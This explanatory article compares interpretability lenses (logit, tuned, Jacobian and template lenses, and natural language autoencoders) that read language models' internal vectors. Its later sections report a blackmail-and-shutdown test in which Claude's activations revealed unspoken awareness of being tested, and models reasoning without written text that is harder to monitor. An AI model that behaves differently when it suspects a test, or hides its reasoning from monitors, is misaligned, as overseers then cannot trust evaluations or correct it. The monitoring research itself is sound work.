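The tuned lens also helped detect prompts that contained an instruction to give a wrong answer. The detector learned how predictions normally change from layer to layer and flagged prompts whose predictions changed in unusual ways. On a sentiment task, it scored a perfect 1.00 at separating these prompts from normal ones with the tuned lens and 0.61 with the logit lens, while guessing would score 0.5. But a simpler detector that used the vectors of one middle layer directly also scored 1.00, and the tuned lens beat it on only one of nine tasks.

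### Does the translator add something of its own?

A trained map can use any regularity that links an early vector to the final prediction, whether or not the model uses it. In the toy model, suppose, as in the previous section, that the feed-forward layer cancels whatever the attention layer wrote in the first coordinate and always adds 6 to the second. If every context ends in "the", the starting vector is always (1, −1), and the final stream is always (1, h₂ + 6), where h₂ is the second coordinate after the attention layer. A translator with the matrix rows (0, 0) and (0, 1) and the vector (1, 6) computes this final stream exactly from the stream after the attention layer. The tuned lens would therefore give "queen" a probability of 0.378 at that point, although in the model only the feed-forward layer makes "queen" likely.

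Belrose and colleagues reply that they train the translator to match the model's own prediction, not the correct next token, so learning facts about language that the model lacks would not lower the translator's loss. They also tested whether the lens and the model depend on the same directions in the residual stream.

For the second reply, the researchers devised causal basis extraction, which searches for the direction in the residual stream with the most influence on the lens's predictions, then for the most influential direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. To measure a direction's influence, they erased it and took the average KL divergence between the lens's predictions before and after. Erasing a direction means replacing the stream's component along it with that component's average over the data. They then erased each direction from the model's own residual stream and ran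 the remaining layers.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. Another test, on Pythia 160M, replaced the values along the ten most influential directions with those from another text, and measured whether the lens's and the model's predictions changed in similar ways. The changes were more similar in later layers, and somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

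This is a good answer to the objection that the lens relies on features the model doesn't use. It doesn't rule out the shortcut in the toy model, where the lens and the model use the same coordinate but the lens gives the result one layer early. Later work found the same problem in much larger models.

### What the softmax formula implies for earlier layers

The formula P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) holds only for the vector just before the unembedding matrix. The logit lens replaces that vector with norm(h_l), from an earlier layer. The log-odds of two tokens under the lens are linear in norm(h_l), but they come from P_l, a distribution the model never uses to choose a token. The model's final log-odds depend on h_l through all the remaining layers, and also on the streams at earlier positions.

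In the toy model, changing the stream after the attention layer from (7, 1) to (−7, 1) changes the lens's log-odds of "king" against "queen" from 2.8 to −2.8. But the feed-forward layer then adds 8 to the first coordinate instead of subtracting 6, so the final stream is still (1, 7) and the prediction doesn't change. The difference between two unembedding vectors is a valid probe for λ(x), but in an earlier layer it may measure something that has no effect on the output.

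Park and colleagues' theorems about concept directions therefore don't automatically apply to earlier layers. The Jacobian from h_l to λ, which Wang and colleagues use for steering, approximates how a small change in h_l changes λ. But the Jacobian varies with context, so it doesn't give a single direction for a concept across the whole layer.

Experiments show that linear concepts also exist in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues describe a small GPT model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, but probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The model's tokens are moves and none of them means "my piece", so a logit lens can't show this concept as a token, however clearly the stream represents it.

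For a similar reason, the logit lens may not show content that later positions need. Suppose the toy model has a third coordinate that is zero in all token vectors. An attention layer could write a number there for a later position to read. The number would affect the lens only through the normalisation, so the ranking of tokens would be the same with or without it.

### Lenses that account for later layers

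A linear map can describe nearly the whole computation for a single input, but each input has a different map. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) finds this map by fixing the nonlinear parts of each layer (the attention weights, normalisation divisors and feed-forward gates) at their values for that input. The Jacobian of the resulting network then reproduces the output vector almost exactly.

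Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, average ordinary Jacobians over many inputs instead. For each layer they compute

J_l = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_l(t)

over 1,000 texts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. The matrix J_l gives the average effect of a small change at layer l on the final residual stream, now or later in the text. Their Jacobian lens is

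P_l(y | x) ∝ exp(norm(J_l h_l)·γ(y))

This method is the same as the logit lens when J_l is the identity. Like the tuned lens, it uses one matrix per layer, but it computes the matrix from measured effects instead of fitting it to the final prediction.

In the toy model, the first coordinate after the attention layer has no effect on the final stream, so J_l has the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). It turns (7, 1) into (0, 1), and the Jacobian lens gives "king" and "queen" a probability of 0.472 each. The logit lens ranked "King" second because of the first coordinate, which the feed-forward layer then cancels. The tuned lens gave the model's final answer. The Jacobian lens shows that the attention layer's result adds only a preference for lower case to the final stream.

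The three lenses behave differently in Claude Sonnet 4.5 too. For a prompt whose answer, "red", requires the model to identify Mars first, the top tokens were roughly these:

| Depth in the network | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% to 58% | fragments such as "vah" and "valea" | "red" | "color" |
| Above 58% | "Mars", then "red" | "red" | "Mars", then "red" |

The tuned lens predicts a word before the model has computed the answer, by using early signs of what kind of word it will be and choosing the most likely word of that kind. In roughly the first third of the network, its matrix is nearly the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens comes from the vector b_l, which is the same for every input. Close agreement between a lens and the final prediction is therefore weak evidence that the lens shows what the model has computed so far.

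Gurnee and colleagues tested this on six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts best in all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was small in two sets. The tuned lens came last overall, and it recovered almost none of them when the next token was only a full stop or a line break. However, the tuned lens agreed most with the model's next-token prediction, and the Jacobian lens agreed least.

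The Jacobian lens also did better in interventions. On prompts that require several steps, removing its direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing the logit or tuned lens's direction. Swapping its directions for two intermediate concepts also changed the answer to match more often than swapping the other lenses' directions, in all three sizes of Claude tested.

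A lens can show content unrelated to the next token. Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the Jacobian lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven", and in the last layers "edly", the next token. The logit lens also showed "nine" and "seven". Gurnee and colleagues still consider the logit lens very useful, especially in later layers.

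### Limits of the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens still ends with the unembedding matrix, so it scores only single tokens. In Sonnet 4.5, "blackmail" appears only as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". A list such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" also leaves out how the concepts relate. A comment in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* adds that the lens identifies the model's variables but not how the model computes them. The readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and nobody knows whether those layers contain nothing to name or contain something the lens fails to read.

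Short lists of tokens also capture little of the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues approximated residual-stream vectors by sums of a few token directions, typically 25 at most, and these sums never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. But this small part has a large effect on what the model reports. They asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. They then swapped the vector for the chosen item with the vector for another item. Swapping only the part made of token directions put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest, which has about 93% of the variance.

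The Jacobian lens may not work in small models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that it did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested. It ranked the correct answer 11,184th in the first layer tested and only 405th in the ninth. This is partly unsurprising, since the Jacobian lens is also the worst of the three at predicting the next token in Claude. But the replication reports that it did worse even on the task where its theory predicts an advantage. The replication used 30 texts, and later 150, instead of 1,000, but this is probably not the main reason for the poor results, because 10 texts were enough for the lens to beat the others on Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues studied only large production models and don't know how their results depend on model size.

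Some positions contribute very noisy Jacobians to the average. To reduce this noise, the J++ lens, a preliminary result in *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026), sorts each layer's vectors into clusters and computes a Jacobian for each cluster. It then combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It also computes the Jacobians with a modified backward pass from another variant, the R-lens, and filters out spurious tokens. The result is still one matrix per layer, followed by the unembedding matrix. The J++ lens found intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier version. A family tree of the variants as of November 2026 appears in *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026).

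### From tokens to sentences

Gurnee and colleagues also describe the template lens, which doesn't need the unembedding matrix. For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write passages that lead up to the word without using it. They averaged the residual stream at the end of these passages, subtracted the overall average and multiplied the result by the inverse of the stream's covariance matrix. The dot product of this vector with a new residual stream gives the word's score. This works for words of several tokens too, so the lens finds "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answers "Russian". After the researchers swap the vector for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven", it answers "German". The method requires a list of words in advance, and it shares some of the tuned lens's faults because it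 learns from contexts where the word comes next.

A natural language autoencoder describes a residual-stream vector in free text (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). It starts as two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the vector and writes the description. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and has to reproduce the vector. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the reconstruction as close as possible. Neither copy applies the unembedding matrix to the vector, although the verbaliser uses its own unembedding matrix to choose each word of the description.

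The objection to the tuned lens applies more strongly here, because a verbaliser can do far more computation of its own than a single matrix can, and the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. A fluent description could include plausible guesses about the text, so the evidence that the descriptions are informative is indirect. In three Claude models, the descriptions revealed more about matters such as a user's occupation as training went on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked their case studies with other methods, and automated auditors that had the descriptions did better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

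The descriptions can contain things the model doesn't write. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer who planned to shut it down. It refused without mentioning that the situation might be a test, but the descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the descriptions indicated awareness of a test in more than 5% of cases in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model rarely mentioned it in its output. Activation oracles, a related approach, are language models trained to answer questions about their own internal vectors. They appear under December 2025 in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a copy of Anthropic's research feed.

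Developers have a practical reason to want such tools, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's internal vectors.
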